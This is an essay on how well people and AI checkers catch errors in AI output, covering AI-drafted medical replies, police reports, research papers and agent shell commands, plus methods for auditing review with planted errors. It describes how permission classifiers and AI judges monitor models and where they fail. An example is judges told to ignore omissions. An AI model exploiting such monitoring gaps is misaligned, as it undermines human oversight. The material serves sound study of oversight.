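| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
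|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. They disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier was right about 800 of them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (5%). Blocking a command if either the tester or the classifier objected would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

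Every command in this comparison was dangerous, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is so large that these limitations would need to have a very large effect to reverse it.

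The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repetition makes people less attentive, and it is more direct evidence than Yu and colleagues' approval rates because the right answer was known. But testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for example by approving requests faster from the start.

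Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

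The 97% figure covers only the requests that users still see. About half of active users of the command-line version have created rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Someone who pre-approves all routine commands may refuse a larger share of the remaining requests without having become more careful.

Experienced users rely less on approving each step. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarises another Anthropic study, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic notes, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),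 that manual approval is the default, so some users may be adjusting the product to their existing preferences as they get to know it.

These users may have moved from checking every command to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That could be better oversight, because an interruption reflects something the user noticed. But an interruption could come too late to stop a command that deletes data instantly. The interruption rate is not enough to judge the users' oversight, because it does not show whether the interruptions were justified or how many problems the users missed.

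Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because users know what they want the program to do, whereas the danger in a command may depend on a technical detail. Many rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the higher rate does not mean that users are better at spotting danger in plans.

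In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If auto mode's classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and repeated blocks bring back manual approval. Users therefore mainly see what the classifier has flagged, and the dangerous commands it misses run without anyone's approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

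## Reports and messages drafted by AI

AI systems now draft replies to patients, notes of medical consultations, police reports and research papers. A reviewer can't test these drafts by running them, as a developer can with a program, so they have to compare them with a source, such as a medical record or a recording, or with what they already know. Most of these drafts have no flags marking possible errors, so the reviewer has to find any errors unaided.

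### Patient messages with planted errors

Patients in the US often message their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help answer them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 practising primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained serious errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

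At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. One physician corrected all four. The other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply, and together they made at most 24 corrections, or about 1.3 each on average.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that counted every edited draft as an override would report an override rate of 55% to 65% for these four drafts, although at most 35% of the physicians corrected the error in each.

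Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, they might do even worse in a clinic where fewer than four in 18 drafts are faulty. But the experiment was a simulation with invented patients, and doctors who know their patients may notice things that these physicians could not.

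Clinicians leave many drafts unused in everyday work, but this does not necessarily show vigorous oversight. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so in many cases nobody had judged the draft to be wrong. Clinicians may also discard a sound draft because of its style. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use in other pilots too, and drafts that were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

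### What a medical note leaves out

The reply about the sick child gave general advice on stomach viruses and omitted the warning that the child needed urgent care. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the omission. Omissions seem harder to find than false statements because the reader has no wrong sentence to notice.

Omissions are also common in the notes that AI "scribes" draft from recordings of medical consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Companies often check such notes with an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges notice omissions.

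The researchers started with notes that they had corrected against the transcripts, then made copies with one error each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered something. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty copy a lower score than the correct one, counting ties as half. A judge that guessed would get 50%. Eight versions of the judge got between 79% and 94% for additions and alterations, but only between 50% and 63% for omissions.

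In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best version that used numerical scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, so it was close to useless for detecting omissions.

Fox and colleagues think the judges miss omissions because an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves no text to check against the transcript. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of correct ones. Another found fewer omissions but raised fewer false alarms, and it named the missing fact so a reviewer would know what to check. Neither worked well when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding left out of the examination section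 but mentioned in the conclusion.

Some AI judges ignore omissions because their developers instructed them to. Composo, the company where Fox works, used a judge whose instructions stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but adding a request to report important omissions did. A doctor who did not know about the instruction could easily assume that the note was complete because the judge reported no omissions.

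People do not seem to have the same blind spot. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of false statements. In one study collected by Fox and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists found an average of 62% of the words missing from reports, with individual results from 42% to 92%. That task was easier because the surrounding text can reveal a missing word.

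The contrast between people and AI judges is suggestive at best. Biro and colleagues' experiment included only four errors, so one unusually easy or hard error could have produced the similar rates. Nobody has tested doctors on the same notes as the AI judges.

If the contrast is real, AI judges could help reviewers who keep looking for omissions themselves and harm those who stop. Suppose a batch of notes contains 60 omissions and 40 false statements, and a doctor working alone finds 30% of each, or 18 omissions and 12 false statements. The judge finds 8% of the omissions and half of the false statements, which is roughly what the best of the eight versions managed on texts with physician-labelled errors. If the doctor accepts every correct flag and the two make their errors independently, together they find about 21 omissions and 26 false statements. If the doctor stops looking for omissions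 but still checks for false statements, they find only about 5 omissions and the same 26 false statements.

| Who searches for errors | False statements caught | Omissions caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 12 | 18 | 70 |
| Judge alone, with the doctor checking its flags | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Doctor and judge | 26 | 21 | 53 |

A doctor who checks only what an AI judge flags leaves more errors than one who works without the judge, even though every flag they accept leads to a real correction.

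Comparing AI drafts with what clinicians wrote is not a reliable way to count errors. Fox and colleagues used AI to check 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and found that every note differed in some important way. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies with real responses and used it in a study of 146,000 patient conversations. Such a tool can process far more messages than a panel of doctors, but when a draft and a doctor's reply differ, someone still has to find out which is right.

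### Police reports whose first draft disappears

Police officers should be well placed to correct AI-drafted reports because they witnessed the events described. Axon's Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn an officer's body camera audio into a police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the product, examined police records and Axon's manuals to learn how departments use Draft One.

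EFF (2025) found that Draft One works only from what people say and does not analyse the video. It inserts bracketed placeholders where officers may want to add their own observations, but officers can delete them. Officers are supposed to correct any misinterpretations in the draft. They then sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and made the changes needed to match their recollection.

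Memory is a weak standard for this check. An officer who reads the draft first may come to remember the event as the draft describes it, much as Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint led FBI examiners to see features that were not in the crime-scene print. Comparing the draft with the recording would be a better test, but it would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

After signing, the officer copies the text into the report, and the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager said in a panel discussion, "We don't store the original draft and that's by design," and added that the company did not want to create more "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon's activity logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed.

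Without the AI's draft, nobody can count how often officers overrode it. Suppose auditors compare 100 finished reports with the video and find 20 errors. The drafts may have contained 80 errors, of which the officers corrected 60. They may have contained 20, of which the officers corrected none. Or they may have contained none, and the officers introduced all 20. The finished reports would look the same in each case, but the first case calls for better software, the second for more careful reviewers, and in the third the officers should have left the drafts unchanged.

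Running the software again on the same recording might not recover the missing draft, since it could produce a different text. The missing draft also makes it harder to hold officers responsible. EFF points out that if an officer's testimony in court contradicts the report, the officer can blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and this would be hard to disprove.

An Axon director defends the design by noting that officers who write reports in a word processor do not have to save every version. EFF replies that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas a Draft One report has two sources. EFF has the stronger argument on oversight, because an officer who rewrites their own sentence is not checking a machine's work, and courts rely on the officer's signature on a Draft One report as evidence that someone checked it.

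Some departments cannot find the reports that were drafted with AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, which requires a disclosure at the end of each report, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. In July 2025, California lawmakers were considering a bill, SB 524, that would require police to disclose the use of AI and keep the first draft for as long as the final report.

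### Researchers who know the question better than the AI

In the medical and police examples, the reviewer has limited time and the draft usually looks plausible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested review by people with far more knowledge and time. They gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for a leading conference.

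The authors rejected both agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other 1, and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts. The agents had completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a particular change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same question, called this "a huge leap".

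These reviewers had answered the question themselves before they saw the agent's work, so they had in effect made an independent first judgement. That helped them recognise a bad argument in a long technical paper. Ordinary reviewers are less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate committees at a major AI conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

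But the authors' knowledge could also have made them unfair. They knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The AI reviewing tools offer a partial check, since they had no earlier answer to defend. A separate AI reviewer that the agents consulted during the work never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but more mildly, and it listed the most serious faults among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

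This agreement makes it more likely that the rejections were right, but two rejected papers cannot show how well either kind of reviewer tells good work from bad, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. To measure this, Kirgis and colleagues would need some AI-written papers that deserve acceptance. They plan to test newer models on more questions. Each review takes experts days, so few organisations could check everyday AI output this way.

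### Video ads and the value of blind labels

AI can also flag possible faults in AI-made work for a person to check. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied 120 AI-generated video ads made by their own company, Anoki, each 15 seconds long with four or five scenes. Separate AI judges checked for different kinds of problem, such as a product that did not match its catalogue photographs or a mispronounced word. Five employees reviewed the ads with the judges' findings on screen and accepted or rejected each one.

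Reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products but rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags (82%). Accepting a finding automatically copied it into the reviewer's own answer, so the system itself produced some of the agreement between reviewer and judge. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that the product judge was good and the pronunciation judge was bad.

Blind labels avoid this problem. People who have not seen the judge's output decide whether each item is defective, and researchers compare their answers with the judge's flags. The labellers found a defective product in 29 of 120 scenes from other ads. The product judge flagged 26 of those 29, but also 30 of the 91 scenes without a defect, so only 26 of its 56 flags (46%) were right. For the pronunciation judge, 31% of flags were right on narration from an earlier voice system and 21% in a later sample.

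The reviewers' frequent rejection of pronunciation flags therefore looks reasonable. If 21% to 31% of flags are right, accurate reviewers should reject 69% to 79%, close to the 82% that these reviewers rejected. But the similar rates do not prove that they rejected the right flags.

The 75% acceptance rate for product findings looks much too high beside a precision of 46%, but the two figures come from different ads. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the reviewed ads and only 47% in the blind-labelled set, perhaps because the reviewed ads had more defects. If d is the share of defective scenes, and the judge again flagged 90% of defective scenes and 33% of sound ones, then

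0.90d + 0.33(1 − d) = 0.70.

This gives d ≈ 0.65, and about 84% of the judge's flags would have been right. The reviewers would then have accepted slightly too few of them.

However, another comparison suggests that reviewers may have deferred to the judge too often. Two people reviewed 60 of the same ads with the judges' findings hidden, and on average they marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers had marked it wrong in 58%. The judge had flagged 68% of these scenes. If only 26% were really defective, at most 38% of its flags could have been right, and an acceptance rate of 75% would mean that reviewers often accepted flags that were wrong.

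Which estimate is closer depends on how many defects people miss when nothing draws their attention to them, and they probably miss quite a few. One of the two reviewers marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, while the typical review became much shorter. The same reviewer's marks had not declined this way with the findings on screen. The two reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. None of this shows that the extra marks made with the judge's help were correct, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how many were. Blind labels for the reviewed ads would show which estimate is closer, provided the labellers looked carefully enough to notice subtle defects.

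The contrast between products and pronunciation may be partly due to how easily people can check a flag. For a pronunciation flag, the reviewer can replay the line and hear whether the narrator says the word correctly. A product flag may require comparing a moving object with several photographs to see whether a buckle has the right shape. Reviewers who can check a flag easily can form their own view, so their decisions should be fairly accurate, but they have more reason to rely on the judge when checking is hard.

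Reviewers accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product, which is easy to see, but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings, so they did not simply accept whatever was hard to check. Perhaps the text findings were usually right and reviewers could see that, while they were less sure about the others. Without blind labels for each kind of finding, nobody can tell whether the 61% was too high or too low.

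Agarwaal and colleagues set the product judge to flag too much, because a missed defect can reach customers, while a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click. But if reviewers accept many false flags, the company throws away or reworks usable ads. Under its rules, one scene with a wrong product is normally enough to reject the whole ad, and the reviewers' marks would have led to the rejection of 117 of the 120 ads.

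In 60 of the 88 reviews in which someone reported a problem with the script, the script judge had flagged nothing. The company therefore asks reviewers about every aspect of an ad, whether or not a judge has flagged it.

### Flags on research papers

Some errors that AI reviewers look for in research papers, such as a wrong number or a misrepresented source, are easier to define than poor judgement. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewing systems on them. One was their own system, Skepthical, which reads cited papers and checks calculations with other software. The table compares the shares of planted errors found by Skepthical and by GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

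| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 53.3% | 18.2% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 91.1% | 79.5% |
| General | 82.2% | 84.4% | 72.7% |

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on unaltered copies of the papers to measure false flags. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and claimed mathematical errors were the main source of false positives. An editor therefore has particular reason to check a claimed mathematical error before returning the paper to its authors.

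Those flags were hard to classify because a published paper can contain real mistakes that nobody planted. The researchers had other AI models and software check each flag and classify it as correct, false or ambiguous. Counting every flag on an unaltered copy as false would have penalised the systems for finding real mistakes, much as some breast-screening studies do when they count a dismissed flag as a false alarm. For mathematical flags, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics component, which was also part of the test, so the high number of false mathematical flags may partly reflect that component's limits.

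A lack of flagged errors is least reassuring for citations. GPT-5.5 missed more than four in five of the citation errors in astrophysics, and even Skepthical missed about half. A human reviewer with time for only one extra check could reasonably choose to read the most important cited papers. The benchmark does not cover whether a paper's question is worth asking or its experiments are well chosen, and the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study found the worst faults in those areas.

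### When a flag replaces the ordinary review

A reviewer could check a flag and then search the rest of the case, but time is limited, and an organisation may decide that checking the flag is enough. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of food-assistance payments described earlier, uses this approach in its combined design. After checking every flag, reviewers turn to the unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error.

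The simulation assumes that AI can find only errors that are visible in the case file. It can catch a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip, because both figures are in the file, but it can't catch a second job that the applicant never mentioned. Suppose one household's case has both errors. The AI flags the copied wage and the reviewer corrects it, but nobody looks for the second job. If the AI had raised no flag, the household could have received an ordinary review, and a check of its earned income would have had a 50% chance of finding the second job.

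A false flag has the same effect. In the simulation, one flag in five is false by assumption, so some households lose their ordinary review because the AI reported an error that did not exist. A reviewer who is right to dismiss such a flag may still leave a real error in the case, yet the dismissal would be counted as a success in a record of overrides.

The design is attractive because reviewers can correct errors much faster by checking flags. The simulation allows five minutes per flag and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which about 9.6 are real errors, and correct about 7.7 of them. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes. If one in five of those parts contained an error, a reviewer making six checks an hour would correct only about 0.6 errors. Under the simulation's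 main assumptions, reviews guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined design.

The simulation also tested a less drastic rule, in which reviewers check the flags in a case and give its other parts an ordinary review. For the same staff time, this generally left more payment errors uncorrected, because reviewers reached fewer cases. An agency with a fixed budget may be right to give up the second search, even though it knows that some flagged cases contain errors the AI could not detect. The programme can still find out how many through monthly audits, in which state auditors re-examine a random sample of households and interview them again. These audits can uncover an undisclosed job whether or not the AI flagged the case.

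## How to test a review process with its own disagreements

Audits of finished cases, like the monthly ones in the food-assistance programme, show how many errors remain but not whether the reviewer, the machine or both were responsible. To find out, an organisation needs the reviewer's and the machine's separate answers, as well as the correct one. It can collect these by building a test into its ordinary work.

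### The steps of the test

The organisation draws a random sample of cases before anyone knows which ones the machine will flag. A reviewer records a judgement on each case before seeing the machine's output. Without that earlier judgement, the log entry would be the same whether the reviewer reached the machine's answer independently or accepted it without looking at the case.

Experience at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, suggests that this step can uncover hidden disagreements. Firearms examiners there normally see a colleague's notes and conclusions when verifying their work, but not in a blind verification. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind verifications. *Blind testing in firearms*, which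 covers 51 mock cases at the same laboratory, mentions only one such difference. The cases varied, and the laboratory's policy on consultations dates only from 2018, so the real gap between the two disagreement rates may be smaller.

After seeing the machine's output, the reviewer gives a final answer, and the log records the reviewer's first and final answers and the reason for any change. Suppose the reviewer's first answer differs from the machine's in 40 cases. The reviewer switches to the machine's answer in 25 of them, which corrects 18 errors and introduces 7. In the other 15, the reviewer keeps the first answer and is right in 6. An ordinary log would show only those 15 overrides, with a precision of 40%. The fuller log shows that the reviewer was right in 13 of the 40 cases before seeing the machine's output and in 24 afterwards, while the machine was right in 27.

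Reviewers' reasons for overriding the machine help an organisation decide what to change, for example if many mistaken overrides cite the same kind of evidence. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) requires a record of who rejected a result, when and why.

Next, a panel establishes the correct answer in every discordant case and in a random sample of agreed ones. Its members should have more time or better information than the reviewer had, such as follow-up records. They should not know who gave which answer, or whether the reviewer and the machine disagreed. If they know who gave an answer, they may side with a colleague, and if they see only discordant cases, they will know that somebody made a mistake in each. The panel must also investigate dismissed flags as thoroughly as accepted ones, or verification bias will make the dismissals look correct.

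Letting the two sides talk until they agree is a poor substitute for a panel. In the one disagreement mentioned in *Blind testing in firearms*, the second examiner correctly concluded that two bullets came from the same gun. After a discussion, both examiners reported the comparison as inconclusive. The bullets were badly distorted and a manager thought the caution appropriate, but the final report alone would not have shown that one examiner had been right.

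The panel needs the cases where the reviewer and the machine agreed, because an error they both make produces no disagreement. People who check each other's work can also make the same error. In one of Houston's mock cases, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory then added a third check.

When errors are rare, even a large random sample contains few of them. The organisation therefore also plants known errors in material the machine has left unflagged, then runs the machine on the altered items to make sure it still doesn't flag them. The planted errors should include each important type, such as omissions and false statements in a medical note. The test should also include some items known to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

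| Material | What the organisation checks | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant cases | All of them | Who was right, in each direction |
| Flags the reviewer upheld | A random sample | How many false alarms both accepted |
| Unflagged items the reviewer accepted | A random sample | How many real errors both missed |
| Planted errors | Whether the reviewer found each one | The detection rate where the machine gives no help |

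Results should be reported separately for each direction of override and each type of error, because the precision that makes an override worthwhile differs by direction. A single accuracy figure can also hide what reviewers are good at. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) gave difficult fingerprint pairs to 44 experts and 44 novices. The experts judged about 83% of the pairs correctly and the novices about 59%. But the experts were only slightly better at recognising prints from the same finger (77% against 70%). Most of their advantage came from pairs that did not match, which they judged correctly 88% of the time, compared with 48% for the novices.

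Robson and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs and recording "inconclusive" separately from definite answers. Equal numbers make both error rates easier to estimate. But the face-matching experiments showed that people behave differently when mismatches are rare, so tests hidden in live work should keep errors rare too.

### Mock cases in a forensic laboratory

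Houston's laboratory has tested its staff with mock cases since 2015. A quality team outside the laboratory sections invents suspects and addresses, prepares evidence, and sends it through the police property room. The team submits requests in the names of real officers, with their consent. By 2018 the target was for mock cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly work.

Hundl and colleagues report that staff completed 901 of these tests by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. Excluding the blind verifications, which examiners knew about, analysts recognised 51 of 861 as tests, or about 6%. The clues included handwriting that was too neat for a police officer and a gun that one examiner thought "smelled familiar". Analysts who correctly identify a test receive a coffee-shop gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar. The reward helps the quality team make better mock cases,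 but it also made analysts more alert to possible tests.

The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the laboratory counted a fingerprint case as satisfactory even if the database search left the right person off the candidate list. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from a US forensic statistics centre, reports that the quality team put 376 prints into 144 mock cases over two years. Examiners never named the wrong person, and when the search returned the right person, they missed that person only twice. Yet they found no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. The search put the correct source in its top ten only 41.7% of the time.

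The quality team could detect these failed searches in the mock cases because it knew whose fingers had made the prints. A test that gave examiners ready-made pairs would have measured their skill but not revealed the failed searches, which were the larger problem.

Direction also mattered in the firearms tests. Across 558 comparisons with a known answer, examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations. But they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of pairs from the same gun and 74% of pairs from different guns. So if a suspect's gun was not involved, examiners would often have failed to rule it out.

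*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme will eventually produce an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it. The firearms results do not yet provide that rate, because the laboratory deliberately chose difficult comparisons to find the limits of the method. To measure its everyday error rate, an organisation needs mock cases as hard as its ordinary ones. Harder cases are better for finding weaknesses, but their results should not be presented as typical.

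### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports plant errors on a far larger scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again with the inserted image removed.

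In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found 79% of those items on average. An officer whose detection rate for fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had about 48% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Performance on the fictional images therefore helps predict whether officers will detect real threats, but only loosely for any single test.

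Planted errors become less useful if reviewers learn to recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate the realism of 600 X-ray images with digitally inserted threats. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the images, 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Officers could score well by looking for signs of editing instead of weapons. Similarly, a code reviewer could learn that planted bugs come from one author or always involve the same kind of mistake.

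In Buser and colleagues' four-year study, officers detected a growing share of the fictional threats. The officers may have improved or grown familiar with the images. The researchers recommend replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, because a test that almost everyone passes does little to identify who needs help.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it measures. Fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, far more often than real ones, and were partly meant to keep officers alert. If an organisation plants errors for one month a year, the detection rate it measures may be higher than the rate in the other eleven months.

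### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers find 15 of 50 planted errors, or 30%. Another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different result, so the organisation should report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share found, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 19% to 44%. The organisation can be fairly confident that reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but not whether they find a fifth or two fifths. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take some 320 planted errors.

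Measuring each type of error separately requires even more errors. If the 50 errors include ten omissions and reviewers find three, the interval for the detection rate on omissions is 11% to 60%, which is almost useless. It is better to test two or three important types properly than ten types with five errors each.

A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is m, the chance of finding all 60 of 60 planted errors is (1 − m)^60. For a miss rate of 5% the chance is about 4.6%, so a perfect score only just rules out a rate that high at 95% confidence. When there are no errors in n cases, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so Houston's zero false identifications in 373 analysed prints is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8%, if the prints count as independent.

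Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 30% of the planted errors and 12 real errors in the same material, there were probably about 40 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 28. The interval of 19% to 44% for the share of planted errors found puts the total between 27 and 63, even before allowing for chance in the number of real errors found. The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, so it will be too low if the real ones are subtler.

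The random sample of agreed cases provides a check that does not depend on this assumption. In the invented batch of 1,000 items, the reviewer accepted 828 that were unflagged, 18 of them defective. A panel that examined 200 of these 828 would expect to find about four defects. The interval for four in 200 is roughly 0.8% to 5%, or between 6 and 42 defects among the 828. This estimate is imprecise, but an override log would not have revealed any of these defects.

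Judging individual reviewers takes more data than judging the process. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 fictional threats per officer. A reliability of 0.9, enough for decisions about someone's job, required 357. In the last six months, when scores were higher and closer together, the numbers rose to 189 and 728. An organisation with 50 planted errors should use the results to improve its procedures rather than to rank its staff.

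### Costs and faults of the test

The Houston laboratory spent roughly 5,000 hours over ten years creating evidence for 4,078 mock cases, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). That is about 1.2 hours per case, before any analysis. The laboratory has kept the programme going, with 350 mock cases in 2024 (Houston Forensic Science Center, *Board of Directors Meeting*, 2026). Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Altering a sentence in a draft report takes much less work than preparing a fake crime-scene sample, but the reviewer still spends time on it, and the panel's work may take more time than everything else. Sampling reduces the workload, so an organisation that lacks the resources for an independent first judgement on every case may still have enough to get one on 5% of them.

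Reviewers may resent secret tests, although experience with them seems to help. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favourably than those whose laboratories did not.

A planted error can do harm if it is not removed before use, and a wrong dose that reached a patient would be worse than most of the errors the test might uncover. Houston limits its mock fingerprint cases to offences for which examiners search only a local database, and checks DNA profiles against an internal list so that staff members' DNA does not enter the national database. Airport systems remove the fictional threat once the officer has responded. A hospital or software company would need its own safeguards. It could plant errors only in copies, or hold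 each altered message or code change until someone has confirmed that the error is gone.

The answer key can be wrong too. In one Houston test, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A laboratory that trusted its key without checking it would have recorded the analyst's finding as a false positive.

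Panels also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. If d is the share of defective items, s the share of defects the panel recognises and f the share of sound items it wrongly calls defective, the panel will report a defect rate of

s × d + f × (1 − d).

If 2% of items are defective, a panel that recognises 90% of defects and wrongly condemns 3% of sound items will report a defect rate of 4.7%, more than double the true rate. To correct for this, the organisation can include planted errors and known sound items in the panel's work, measure how often the panel recognises the errors and condemns the sound items, and use those two rates to estimate the true defect rate from the reported one.

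When reviewers and the machine disagree, random errors by the panel make both look closer to 50% right than they are. If the panel errs at random in a tenth of cases, an override precision of 80% will appear to be about 74%. A bias the panel shares with the reviewers is more dangerous, because the panel would then confirm their mistaken overrides. Senior radiologists, for example, may dismiss the same faint signs as the reviewers they are assessing. Later outcomes, such as interval cancers, are better evidence when the organisation can wait for them.

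### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and that they are aware of automation bias. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

These requirements mostly concern what overseers can do and know. The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not require organisations to measure whether overrides are correct. An organisation could meet much of the article with an override button, clear instructions and a training session on automation bias, even if its reviewers found only 15 of 50 planted errors. Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority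 and support. Organisations could use the test described here to show that they have chosen such people.

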